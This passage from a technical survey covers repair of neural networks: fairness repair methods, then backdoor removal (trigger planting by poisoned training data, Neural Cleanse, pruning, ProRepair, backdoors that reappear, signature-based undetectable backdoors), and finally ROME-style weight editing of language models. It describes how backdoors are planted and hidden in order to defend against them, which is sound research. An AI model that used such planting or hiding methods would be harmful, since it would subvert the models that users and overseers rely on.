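ProF's proof covers only people similar to someone in the repair set. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to cover a whole region of inputs. It also defines fairness differently, requiring that the scores of two people who differ only in the protected attribute be no more than ε apart. Scores within ε of each other can still fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and two people who get the same decision can have scores more than ε apart.

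The method looks for steep slopes, because the score cannot change by a large amount without one. Suppose age is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score may change by at most 0.01 over that range. If it changes by more, its slope must exceed 0.01 at some point. But a slope above 0.01 does not always break the limit, since a slope of 0.05 over a tenth of the range changes the score by only 0.005. The method can therefore flag harmless places, but it does not miss any violation.

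In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each linear region. REGLO can use a mixed-integer program to find the steepest region, exclude it, and repeat until no remaining region is too steep. For each region found, it bounds how far the last hidden layer's values can differ between two people who differ only in the protected attribute. It then computes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that keeps their scores within ε of each other. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is global, and for the l1 and l-infinity norms it becomes a linear program. The region borders stay fixed, but the new weights can make other regions steeper, so REGLO searches again and repairs the old and new regions together.

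Fu and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this process always ends with a network that satisfies the property throughout the chosen region. The argument that a repair always exists relies on setting all the last layer's weights to zero, which gives everyone the same score. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a useful repair.

REGLO's fairness experiment did not carry out the full procedure. It looked for steep places by random sampling and repaired 30 of them in a credit network, with age as the protected attribute and a limit of 0.01 on the score difference. The reported share of sampled pairs that broke the limit fell from 75.5% to 0.0%, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.6%. Fine-tuning on counterexamples reduced accuracy to 68.3% and left 57.4% of the pairs in violation. However, REGLO's repair did not guarantee that the network met the limit everywhere. The largest difference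 found by a search after the repair was 0.028, and the verifier could guarantee only that no difference exceeded 0.29.

In a version of the test limited to people aged 25 to 54, accuracy fell to 69.3%, about the same as approving everyone. Fu and colleagues say the number of linear regions and the verifier's limits make random sampling unavoidable for larger networks, so the guarantee for the whole region is realistic only for small ones.

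### Repairing until the verifier finds nothing

Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, start from a verifier for the whole input domain. Their program, FaVeR, uses one solver to propose which neurons are on or off and another to check whether any pair of people fits that pattern and gets two different decisions. If it finds such a pair, the repair starts:

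1. Each neuron gets a sensitivity score, which is the difference between its values for the two people.
2. FaVeR selects the neurons whose score is above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
3. It adjusts their incoming weights, starting with the last layer, and undoes any adjustment that costs too much accuracy.
4. The verifier looks for another counterexample.

FaVeR starts from the last layer because changing a weight there tends to affect the scores more, so fewer adjustments should be enough. It does not minimize the size of the change.

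The printed adjustment rule can increase unfairness when a weight is negative. It subtracts from each weight an amount proportional to the weight's absolute value, so with a factor of 0.1, a weight of 2 becomes 1.8 but a weight of −2 becomes −2.2. If two people's scores differ because of that negative weight, the adjustment increases the difference. The paper's proof that every small step reduces unfairness assumes that raising any weight of a sensitive neuron would increase unfairness, which is false in this case. Shrinking each weight towards zero would avoid the problem, and the program may already do that.

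A faulty step cannot produce a false proof, because the proof comes from the verifier. Fayyazi and colleagues tested 26 networks with 10 to 900 neurons. Three were already fair, and FaVeR repaired the other 23 until the verifier found no counterexample. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points, and the repairs took between 0.2 seconds and about two minutes. This success rate is an experimental result, since the theory guarantees only that the process stops. The published algorithm returns its latest network even if the verifier still finds counterexamples when the iterations run out.

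Some repaired networks probably give nearly everyone the same answer. All four repaired credit networks ended with an accuracy of 69.33%, the same as the fifth, which had needed no repair. Four of the five bank networks ended at 86.88%, close to the share of customers who decline the offer. Networks of different sizes would be unlikely to have the same accuracy if their predictions still differed. The income networks ended with accuracies that varied between 72% and 84%, so as a group they show no sign of this.

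On the income data, one repaired network still gave different decisions to the two people in 5.31% of sampled similar pairs, although it had passed the fairness verifier. The sampling measure probably counts some pairs as similar that the fairness property does not compare. A network that passed the verifier without repair also gave different decisions in 1.67% of pairs, which supports this explanation.

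When Fayyazi and colleagues ran REGLO on their networks, it lowered average accuracy on the income data from 82.3% to 63.0%, compared with 80.1% for FaVeR. On the bank data, REGLO repaired only 60% of the networks, and average accuracy fell to 27.9%. They blame REGLO's objective, which minimizes the weight change without considering accuracy. On the credit data, both methods gave an accuracy of 69.33%, which is further evidence that the repaired credit networks approve almost everyone.

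### Switching neurons off

The methods so far concern individual fairness. *NeuFair* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) improves group fairness by switching off some hidden neurons, which is equivalent to setting their outgoing weights to zero. It leaves the other weights unchanged.

The fairness measure compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, separately among people whose correct answer is positive and among those whose correct answer is negative. The gap is the larger of the two differences between groups. Unlike a gap in overall rates, it can be zero when the groups receive positive predictions at different rates, if the share of people whose correct answer is positive also differs between them.

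There are 2ᴺ ways to choose which of N hidden neurons to switch off. NeuFair searches these by simulated annealing, changing one neuron at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the objective, and accepts one that raises it with probability e^(−increase/temperature). The temperature falls slowly, so the search can escape local minima early on but is less likely to accept increases later.

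The repair minimizes the gap plus a penalty, which is three times the original gap and applies if the F1 score falls below 98% of its original value. If the original gap was 10 points, a network with a gap of 2 points but too low an F1 score would have a total of 32. The F1 score combines the share of the network's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. In the bank data, a network that always predicts "no" is 88% accurate, but it finds no positive cases, so its F1 score is zero or undefined. The penalty therefore rules out that network, which an accuracy limit might allow.

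The results are averages over ten runs, measured on data that the search had not used:

| Task | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 11.6 points | 7.3 points | 85.1% to 84.9% |
| Income, race | 8.3 | 5.0 | 85.1% to 84.9% |
| Reoffending, sex | 2.5 | 2.9 | 96.9% to 95.7% |
| Reoffending, race | 3.0 | 2.2 | 96.9% to 95.7% |
| Bank offer, age | 14.7 | 7.3 | 84.0% to 88.8% |
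| Credit default, sex | 9.0 | 2.7 | 76.9% to 79.0% |
| Use of medical care, race | 20.6 | 8.4 | 78.8% to 85.3% |

The gap shrank in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, the gap was small to begin with, and five of the ten runs widened it. Dasu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy in the last three tasks to the fact that switching neurons off produces more negative predictions, which are usually right because 78% to 88% of the correct answers in these datasets are negative. The F1 score, however, fell in every task. Part of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from giving fewer people in either group a positive prediction.

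NeuFair's statistical guarantee covers only its search. A theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the search has found the best combination after k steps, and this limit approaches 1 as k grows. The gap between the limit and 1 shrinks like k⁻ᶜ, where c is smaller than 10⁻²¹ for the bank network. Halving the gap would therefore multiply the number of steps by more than 2 to the power of 10²¹. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that running the required number of steps is infeasible.

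The practical test of the search is more convincing. Checking all 43 million permitted combinations on a small network took 60 hours. One-hour searches found the best combination in two of five runs and came within 0.08 points of the lowest gap in the other three.

Even a perfect search would find only the best combination for the data used in the search. In the bank task, the gap fell to 0.9 points on those data but was 7.3 points on new data. NeuFair therefore gives no guarantee about people outside the sample, whereas ProF's guarantee at least covers everyone similar to the people in its repair set.

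### From individual fairness to group fairness

Repairing individual fairness closes a gap between groups only to the extent that the gap comes from direct use of the protected attribute. If a network adds a bonus to men's scores, removing the bonus narrows the gap. But a repair can also open a gap where there was none. In the earlier hiring example, a repair could replace the rule that depended on gender but had equal group rates with the one that invites everyone with five years of experience, which would create a 20-point gap. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing consistency between individuals without looking at group outcomes can worsen disparities.

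Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain why individual and group fairness conflict. Suppose a network's scores are distributed differently in two groups, and someone wants to make the distributions match while changing the scores as little as possible. The adjustment has to depend on the group, because the same adjustment for everyone would leave the difference in place. Two people with identical features and identical original scores can then get different adjusted scores because they belong to different groups.

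The argument is about adjusting finished scores. A weight repair can also make the network rely less on features that differ between the groups, such as experience in the hiring example. This makes the network less accurate if experience really predicts performance.

Another compromise requires individual fairness only within each group. According to *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), this can be combined with equal group rates even when the groups' features are very different. Women are then treated consistently with other women, and men with other men, but a woman and an otherwise identical man may get different decisions. ProF, REGLO and FaVeR try to prevent such differences, so using them does not remove the need to decide which kind of fairness is required.

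### Proxies

A network that is individually fair in the narrow sense, over the whole domain, behaves as if it had never received the protected attribute. The standard objection to deleting that attribute therefore also applies to such a network. As *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains, other features often reveal the attribute. A name on a résumé can indicate gender, and so can a combination of features such as browsing history.

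For example, suppose that 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men work part-time, and a lender's network approves only people who work full-time. The network approves 20% of the women and 80% of the men. But changing only an applicant's gender never changes the decision, so a verifier would classify the network as fair and ProF would not repair it.

One could also treat the proxy, working hours, as a protected attribute, since ProF can protect several at once. The network would then lose any legitimate information about income that working hours provide. With many weak proxies, protecting each one would leave little information for the decision.

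Another idea is to guess each person's gender from all the other features and require equal rates between the guessed groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this does not guarantee equal rates between the real groups. Suppose there are four districts with 100 applicants each, of whom 90, 60, 40 and 10 are women. The best guess is "woman" in the first two districts and "man" in the other two. If the network approves everyone in the first and third districts, it approves half of each guessed group, but 130 of the 200 women and only 70 of the 200 men.

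A more thorough reply changes who counts as similar. The usual test compares a woman with a man who has the same values for everything else. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) instead compares a female law school applicant with a generated male version of her, whose grades and admission test score are adjusted for the estimated effect of gender. This comparison found more possible cases of discrimination than the usual test did in the same data. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) applies the same idea to other decisions and to several protected attributes at once.

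A repair method could use such counterparts by requiring the same decision for each person and their adjusted version. In the lending example, a woman who works part-time might have a male counterpart who works full-time, and the network would then count as unfair. But someone would have to supply a causal model of how gender affects the other features, and any proof of fairness would depend on that model's accuracy. Another difficulty is that ProF describes similar people with a box of inputs, and a box that contains both a person and a distant counterpart also contains many other people. Requiring the same decision for all of them would change the network more than the comparison needs and push it closer to giving everyone the same answer.

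## Removing a backdoor

After a backdoor is removed, the network should give inputs with the trigger their true labels. This property is harder to write down than a fairness property because usually only the attacker knows what the trigger looks like.

### How altered training data plant a trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four networks. They followed the BadNets method, adding a trigger to 10% to 20% of the training images and changing the labels of those images to the attacker's target class. In the traffic-sign network, the trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. The trained network classified 97.4% of images with the trigger as the target class. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a network trained on unaltered data.

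Training reduces the errors on all the examples, and the altered pictures share only the square and the new label. The network can easily learn to give them all that label if some neurons respond to the square and raise the target class's score enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. These neurons stay near zero on clean pictures, so they don't reduce accuracy there. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a shortcut. The trigger acts like an extra dimension of the input space, and every picture is close to the target class along that dimension.

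Many triggers are harder to notice than a white square. Blend mixes a faint random pattern into the whole picture, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and Input-Aware gives each picture its own trigger. SIG adds a wave pattern to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label in the training data is correct and checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

Someone who buys such a network typically has its weights and some clean pictures. They can try to reconstruct the trigger from the weights or remove neurons that look suspicious. If they later find pictures that set off the backdoor, they can use those to repair the network.

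### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest pattern that sends clean pictures to a given class. It changes each pixel x to

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

where Δ is the pattern's colour at that pixel and m, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the pattern covers it. For each class t, the method minimizes

(error in classifying the altered pictures as t) + λ · (sum of m over all pixels).

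It adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean pictures. Making a clean network classify every picture as a yield sign takes a large pattern. But if "yield" is the attacker's target, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough.

The method then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose the patterns for five classes have sizes 80, 90, 100, 110 and 15. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 75, which have a median of 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a standard correction for bell-shaped data, gives a unit of 14.8. The method flags any class more than 2 units below the median, so it flags the last class, which is 75/14.8 = 5.1 units below.

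All six backdoored networks had a class that scored above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. But in a network that recognizes 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Searching all of that network's classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early.

Detecting a backdoor does not require the exact trigger, but removing it may. Here are the sizes of some original and reconstructed triggers, measured as the sum of m:

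| Network | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, trigger designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311 |

In the last network, the reconstructed pattern is also in a different part of the picture. It sets off the backdoor reliably but has a weaker effect inside the network than the real trigger. The neurons most involved in the backdoor averaged 2.1 on clean pictures, 8.1 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.1 with the real one. A repair just strong enough to stop the reconstructed trigger could therefore fail against the attacker's. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives this mismatch as the reason why retraining on pictures with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels often works poorly. CARE's backdoor repairs also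 relied on reconstructed triggers, so they could fail in the same way.

The search also assumes that the trigger is small and has a single target class. A Blend trigger that covers a 32 × 32 picture at 20% strength has a size of about 205, compared with 16 for the white square, so it may not stand out as small. An "all-to-all" backdoor has no single target class, because its trigger moves each class to the next one.

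### Pruning suspicious neurons

Pruning does not require knowing the trigger. Fine-Pruning (2018) removes neurons that clean pictures barely activate, which should include those reserved for the trigger, and then fine-tunes the network on clean pictures. When Wang and colleagues tried this on their traffic-sign network, accuracy dropped quickly. If the trigger's signal passes through neurons that clean pictures also activate, removing the dormant ones lowers accuracy without stopping the attack.

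Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead prune the neurons that are most sensitive to worst-case disturbances. They found that disturbing a backdoored network's neurons in the worst possible direction makes it misclassify clean pictures as the attacker's class much more readily than an ordinary network would. Their method, ANP, needed clean pictures amounting to only about 1% of the training data.

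Both methods did well on average in a recent test by Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, but they damaged individual classes. The repairer had clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training data. The accuracy columns give the change in percentage points, first over all classes and then in the class that lost most:

| Pictures and trigger | Fine-Pruning: attack success | Overall | Worst class | ANP: attack success | Overall | Worst class |
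|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object, BadNets | 2.2% | 0.0 | −1.6 | 5.1% | −1.2 | −15.5 |
| 100 kinds of object, BadNets | 3.7% | −0.6 | −16.0 | 5.7% | −1.9 | −52.0 |
| 100 kinds of object, WaNet | 6.0% | −1.1 | −15.7 | 2.3% | +2.2 | −16.7 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 0.0% | +0.9 | −10.7 | 3.4% | −0.3 | −7.1 |

The loss of 52 points lowers overall accuracy by only about half a point, because it affects one class in a hundred, the attacker's target. The pruned neurons carried the backdoor, but they had probably also helped the network recognize genuine members of that class. In most of the conditions that Song and colleagues tested, however, a class other than the target lost the most accuracy, and different repair methods tended to harm different classes. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a repaired traffic-sign network still recognizes stop signs.

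These results are also better than a real defender could expect. Song and colleagues tried several settings of each method and kept the most accurate network among those with an attack success rate of at most 10%. Measuring that rate requires the real trigger, which a real defender would not have.

Backdoor defences work much less well on larger pictures. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then tested 16 defences, though not Fine-Pruning or ANP. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, every defence except Metasift either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. Metasift works on the training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has only the finished network.

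### Repairing with 50 captured inputs

Ma and colleagues designed ProRepair to fix faults found after a network is deployed. For example, someone might notice that the network misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, save the picture and label it correctly. The repaired network must classify every saved picture correctly. The defender doesn't need to know which part of the picture is the trigger.

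ProRepair was tested on 24 backdoored networks, spanning four image datasets, two architectures and three triggers (a white square as in BadNets, a Blend pattern and a watermark called TrojanNN). Each repair set contained 50 images with the trigger that the network misclassified. The comparison included PRDNN and APRNN, which use linear programming to edit a late layer. ProRepair instead adjusts the feature extractor until the 50 images have features that the classifier head already labels correctly.

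The other two methods give no guarantee. SEAM makes the network forget what it has learned and then restores its accuracy with clean pictures. I-REPAIR finds the weights most responsible for the errors and fine-tunes them. Both used extra clean pictures, equal to 1% of the training data. Ma and colleagues also changed SEAM so that it could use the 50 triggered pictures, which makes it stronger than the original.

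Each cell below gives two percentages, averaged over the three triggers. The first is accuracy on clean pictures, and the second is the share of triggered pictures outside the repair set that got their true label.

| Network and pictures | Before | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN | SEAM | I-REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, house numbers (SVHN) | 96 / 7 | 95 / 82 | 87 / 12 | 87 / 13 | 67 / 50 | 94 / 22 |
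| ResNet18, traffic signs | 99 / 3 | 98 / 93 | 70 / 14 | 76 / 13 | 79 / 53 | 94 / 33 |
| ResNet18, 10 kinds of object | 94 / 11 | 91 / 73 | 88 / 24 | 88 / 21 | 57 / 30 | 88 / 26 |
| ResNet18, 100 kinds of object | 76 / 3 | 72 / 49 | out of memory | 65 / 4 | 8 / 5 | 64 / 5 |
| VGG11, house numbers (SVHN) | 95 / 7 | 94 / 83 | 47 / 30 | 41 / 39 | 73 / 53 | 93 / 15 |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 98 / 3 | 97 / 86 | 16 / 12 | 11 / 14 | 76 / 47 | 97 / 37 |
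| VGG11, 10 kinds of object | 92 / 11 | 89 / 72 | 25 / 26 | 48 / 24 | 63 / 38 | 87 / 11 |
| VGG16, 100 kinds of object | 71 / 3 | 68 / 43 | 15 / 8 | 13 / 9 | 35 / 5 | 48 / 7 |

In the VGG11 rows for house numbers and for 10 kinds of object, APRNN found no repair for one of the three triggers, so its averages there cover only the other two.

ProRepair corrected all 50 pictures in every network, and so did PRDNN and APRNN whenever they produced a repair. The methods differed greatly in their effect on other pictures. In the VGG11 traffic-sign network with the white square, PRDNN's repair reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 23.0%, and the network got only 15.6% of the other triggered pictures right. After ProRepair's repair, accuracy was 97.3%, and the network got 95.2% of the other triggered pictures right.

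The linear-programming methods did not always damage the network. In the ResNet18 network for house numbers, again with the white square as the trigger, accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 95.9% to 94.6% after PRDNN's repair and to 94.4% after APRNN's. A test on clean pictures would not have revealed a problem, but the repaired networks got only 19.5% and 18.8% of the other triggered pictures right, up from 8.4% before. ProRepair got 94.6% of those pictures right, and 94.9% of clean ones.

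SEAM corrected 76% of the captured pictures on average, and its repairs generalized to unseen triggered pictures better than those of the other alternatives to ProRepair, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. It depends on clean data, and its results generally improved when Ma and colleagues gave it more. I-REPAIR lowered accuracy by only about seven points but corrected just 35% of the captured pictures. It was weakest against the Blend trigger, correcting none of the 50 pictures in three of the eight networks and at most 18 in the others. Giving it more clean pictures did not improve its results against Blend.

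ProRepair was also faster, taking at most 2.3 seconds, while APRNN took between two and 30 minutes and PRDNN between 15 minutes and more than six hours. APRNN and PRDNN could not edit a whole layer of networks this large because the linear program would have needed too much memory. They changed only a block of the layer's weights, so the test does not show how well their full-layer repairs would work.

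Two further tests used backdoors that are harder to reconstruct or to spot in the data. One was an all-to-all backdoor in networks for 10 kinds of object, and the other was SIG in traffic-sign networks:

| Network and backdoor | Before | ProRepair | PRDNN | I-REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, all-to-all | 95 / 3 | 93 / 87 | 95 / 25 | 93 / 78 |
| VGG11, all-to-all | 92 / 4 | 90 / 74 | 92 / 33 | 91 / 52 |
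| ResNet18, SIG | 99 / 1 | 94 / 70 | 37 / 7 | 71 / 33 |
| VGG11, SIG | 98 / 3 | 97 / 60 | 12 / 19 | 93 / 40 |

ProRepair again performed best, though its lead was smaller against the all-to-all backdoor. Its weakest result in the whole comparison was for VGG16 with the Blend trigger and 100 object classes. The repaired network classified all 50 captured pictures correctly but only 29.5% of the other triggered pictures, compared with 69% of clean pictures. None of these figures is an attack success rate, because a misclassified triggered picture may have been assigned to a class other than the attacker's.

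### Why 50 correct answers are not enough

A small example shows why editing the last layer can do so much damage. Suppose the earlier layers turn each picture into two features, and the last layer outputs "stop" if the first is at least as large as the second. A clean stop sign has the features (4, 0). Speed-limit signs have a first feature spread evenly between 0 and 2 and a second feature of 4. The attacker's sticker subtracts 3 from the first feature and adds 4 to the second, so a stop sign with the sticker has the features (1, 4), which puts it in the middle of the speed-limit signs.

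The last layer cannot separate the stickered stop sign from a speed-limit sign with the same features. Any linear rule that labels (1, 4) as "stop" also gives that label either to every speed-limit sign whose first feature is above 1 or to every one whose first feature is below 1. Half the speed-limit signs are therefore labelled "stop", whatever the layer's weights. An earlier layer may still have a separate neuron for the sticker, which is zero when there is no sticker. Setting that neuron's two outgoing weights, −3 and 4, to zero returns every stickered stop sign to (4, 0) and leaves all other pictures unchanged.

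Ma and colleagues plotted the features of a real network before and after repair with each of two methods, APRNN and ProRepair. APRNN left the features in place but moved the borders between classes so far that accuracy fell by nearly 40 points. ProRepair kept the borders and moved the features of pictures containing the trigger, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

This does not explain the house-number network, which kept its accuracy. The likelier problem there is that 50 pictures contain too little information about the trigger. With ten classes, they give 450 inequalities, while a late layer has many thousands of weights. The linear program can satisfy the inequalities with small changes that fit these 50 pictures but have little to do with the white square, and nothing in it favours a change that acts on the trigger. Ma and colleagues suggest a further cause. Backdoors often work through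 neurons that the trigger activates unusually strongly, and those neurons stay on after the repair because PRDNN and APRNN keep the neurons' on/off states for the listed inputs.

ProRepair has no rule that favours the trigger either, but its training step changes the layers where the trigger's signal forms. Weakening that signal helps with all 50 pictures at once, which is probably why the correction usually carries over to other triggered pictures. Its guarantee is still the same as PRDNN's. Both programs proved that the house-number network was right on the 50 captured pictures, yet one of the repaired networks got four out of five other triggered pictures wrong, so proving a network correct on a list of triggered inputs does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

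How many examples would describe the trigger fully? Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves an upper limit for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of the training data:

1. The attacker's training procedure takes labelled examples, with and without the trigger, and produces a network that misbehaves on triggered inputs and only on those.
2. Observing whether this network misbehaves is therefore a way of recognizing the trigger.
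3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good detector.

So nobody can use poisoning to plant a trigger that is too complex for a defender to learn, though the defender may need a lot of examples. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker had altered 10% of the training pictures, while the 50 captured pictures amount to about 0.1% of the training data. Fewer examples may be enough for a simple trigger, since Kaneko's theorem gives only a sufficient number. The theorem also assumes that the defender can get representative triggered examples and tell them from clean ones. A trigger detector alone is not a repair, because someone still has to change the weights or filter the inputs.

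### Backdoors that come back

A repaired network can retain traces of its backdoor even when the attack success rate on the attacker's real trigger is low. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored image classifiers with five existing methods, all of which made the backdoor almost inactive. When they trained the repaired networks a little further on data that included a few triggered pictures, the backdoor returned quickly in all of them. The attack success rate recovered by about 82 points on average after repair with ANP and 85 points after repair with FST, a fine-tuning method. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not develop one from the same training, so the repaired networks must have kept some trace of theirs. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the weights,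 by slightly altering the triggered inputs.

Min and colleagues made a lasting repair by fine-tuning backdoored networks on correctly labeled pictures that contained the attacker's real trigger. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.3%, and the rate rose only to 2.2% after the further training. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about one percentage point. Captured inputs that contain the real trigger are therefore useful even without a linear program or a proof. Repairs based on reconstructed triggers were less durable, which is consistent with the differences Wang and colleagues found between real and reconstructed triggers.

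To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and the repaired network:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W(backdoored) + t · W(repaired).

The mixture of the two networks is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. With most repair methods, the trigger worked again on more than 20% of pictures once the backdoored network's share was somewhat over half. After fine-tuning on the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until that share exceeded 80%. The other methods had stopped too soon, at weights where the trigger no longer worked but a little training could restore it.

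This is a serious problem for methods that seek the smallest weight change. They stop as soon as the listed inputs meet the requirement, but a larger change in the right direction would make a backdoor harder to restore. Min and colleagues did not test PRDNN, APRNN or ProRepair, so it is unknown how easily a backdoor would return after those repairs.

Their own method, PAM, deliberately moves the weights further from those of the backdoored network. At each training step it calculates the correction for a network slightly closer to the backdoored one, where the trigger works better, and applies that correction to the current weights. PAM uses reconstructed triggers, so the defender doesn't need the real one. After the further training, the average attack success rate was 4.6% in the same CIFAR-10 tests, 1.0% on 100 kinds of object and 7.5% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean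 pictures fell by roughly two to five points. PAM resisted the particular retraining that Min and colleagues tried, but it may not resist other kinds.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker who controls the whole training process can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, it outputs the answer the attacker chose. Someone who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers.

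Anyone who read the weights would find this check, but the paper also describes backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has the weights. Finding those would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as finding short vectors in a lattice. This does not contradict Kaneko's theorem, because these backdoors enter through the weights or through the random numbers used in training. A company that trained its own network on photographs from the internet has to worry about poisoned data, while a company that bought a trained network could have a backdoor that no inspection will reveal.

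### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the right output for x is always 3x. A network gives the right output for 99% of inputs, but an attacker has made it wrong at x = 7. To find the output for 7, the defender draws a random number, say 2.4, and runs the network on 9.4 and 2.4. The outputs are 28.2 and 7.2, and their difference is 21, the right answer for 7. The attacker cannot predict which numbers the defender will draw. Each output has about a 1% chance of being wrong, so the difference is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer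 makes an error very unlikely, though the defender never learns whether there was a backdoor at 7.

The method requires random inputs that are each typical of the data but together determine the answer at the point of interest. Averaging the network's answers at points near 7 would work less well, because an attacker could corrupt all the inputs around 7 without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

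That is possible only if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for true labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for yes/no labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. They also prove that no method can work for every distribution of data. The assumptions are about the task, not the network's internals, which the attacker can design in any way as long as the network is accurate on average. A buyer can test that accuracy. But traffic signs have no known pattern of the required kind, since subtracting one photograph from another does not produce a third whose label follows from the first two.

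The guarantee also differs from that of a weight repair. For linear and polynomial functions, the method leaves the network unchanged and computes a corrected answer for one input at a time. For Fourier-heavy functions, it produces a complete new model. In both cases the answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original network had a backdoor, but they may be wrong for some inputs.

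Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the input to misclassify but not the true labels. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues reversed this in a 2024 model, where the attacker chooses the true labelling rule and the input is random. Defence is possible in their model for some classes of rules but not for others.

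## Editing the weights of large language models

The largest classifier that Tao and colleagues repaired has 144 million weights. Large language models have billions, and the largest have more than a trillion. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token is to come next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

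A large model takes longer to repair, but the lack of a precise property is a bigger problem. "Does not give harmful help" does not specify a box of inputs or a list of inequalities on the scores. People can word a harmful request in countless ways, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of just 100 tokens. Whether an answer is harmful also depends on its meaning. Researchers therefore collect a list of test requests and have a second model label each answer as safe or unsafe. The share of answers labelled unsafe is the violation rate, and labelling errors make it less reliable.

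### A rank-one change to one layer

A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads pass information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network called the MLP processes each token separately. Let k be the list of the MLP's neuron values for one token, and W the matrix of weights applied to them. The MLP's output is Wk, the sum of W's columns, each multiplied by the value of its neuron. The model adds this output to a running total that later blocks take as input.

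ROME, a 2022 method for changing a fact in a language model, edits W in a single block. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, class it as a low-rank modification. It works as follows:

1. It runs the model on text that mentions the subject of the fact, and records k at that point.
2. It uses gradient steps to find an output v that would make the model state the new fact.
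3. It changes W so that k produces v.

The new table is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk).

The change is a column vector, v − Wk, multiplied by a row vector, uᵀ, so its rank is one. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the fraction and gives v for any u with uᵀk ≠ 0, so the choice of u affects only how the edit changes the outputs for other inputs. ROME uses u = C⁻¹k, where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text and measures how active the neurons usually are.

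Suppose an MLP has two neurons and W passes their values on unchanged. For k = (1, 1) the output is (1, 1), and it should become (3, 1). In ordinary text, the squares of the two neuron values average 9 and 1, and their product averages zero. Only the first row of W has to change:

| Choice of u | Changes to the two weights | Sum of squared weight changes | Average squared side effect in ordinary text |
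|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 and 1 | 2 | 10 |
| C⁻¹k | 0.2 and 1.8 | 3.28 | 3.6 |

Both edits produce the new output exactly. ROME's edit changes the weights more than the edit found by minimizing the weight change alone, but it disturbs other text much less because it puts most of the change on the neuron that is usually less active.

This formula suits facts, which have a subject and a right answer. Dong and colleagues consider ROME unsuitable for preventing harmful answers because these are a broad class with neither.

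### Reducing harmful answers

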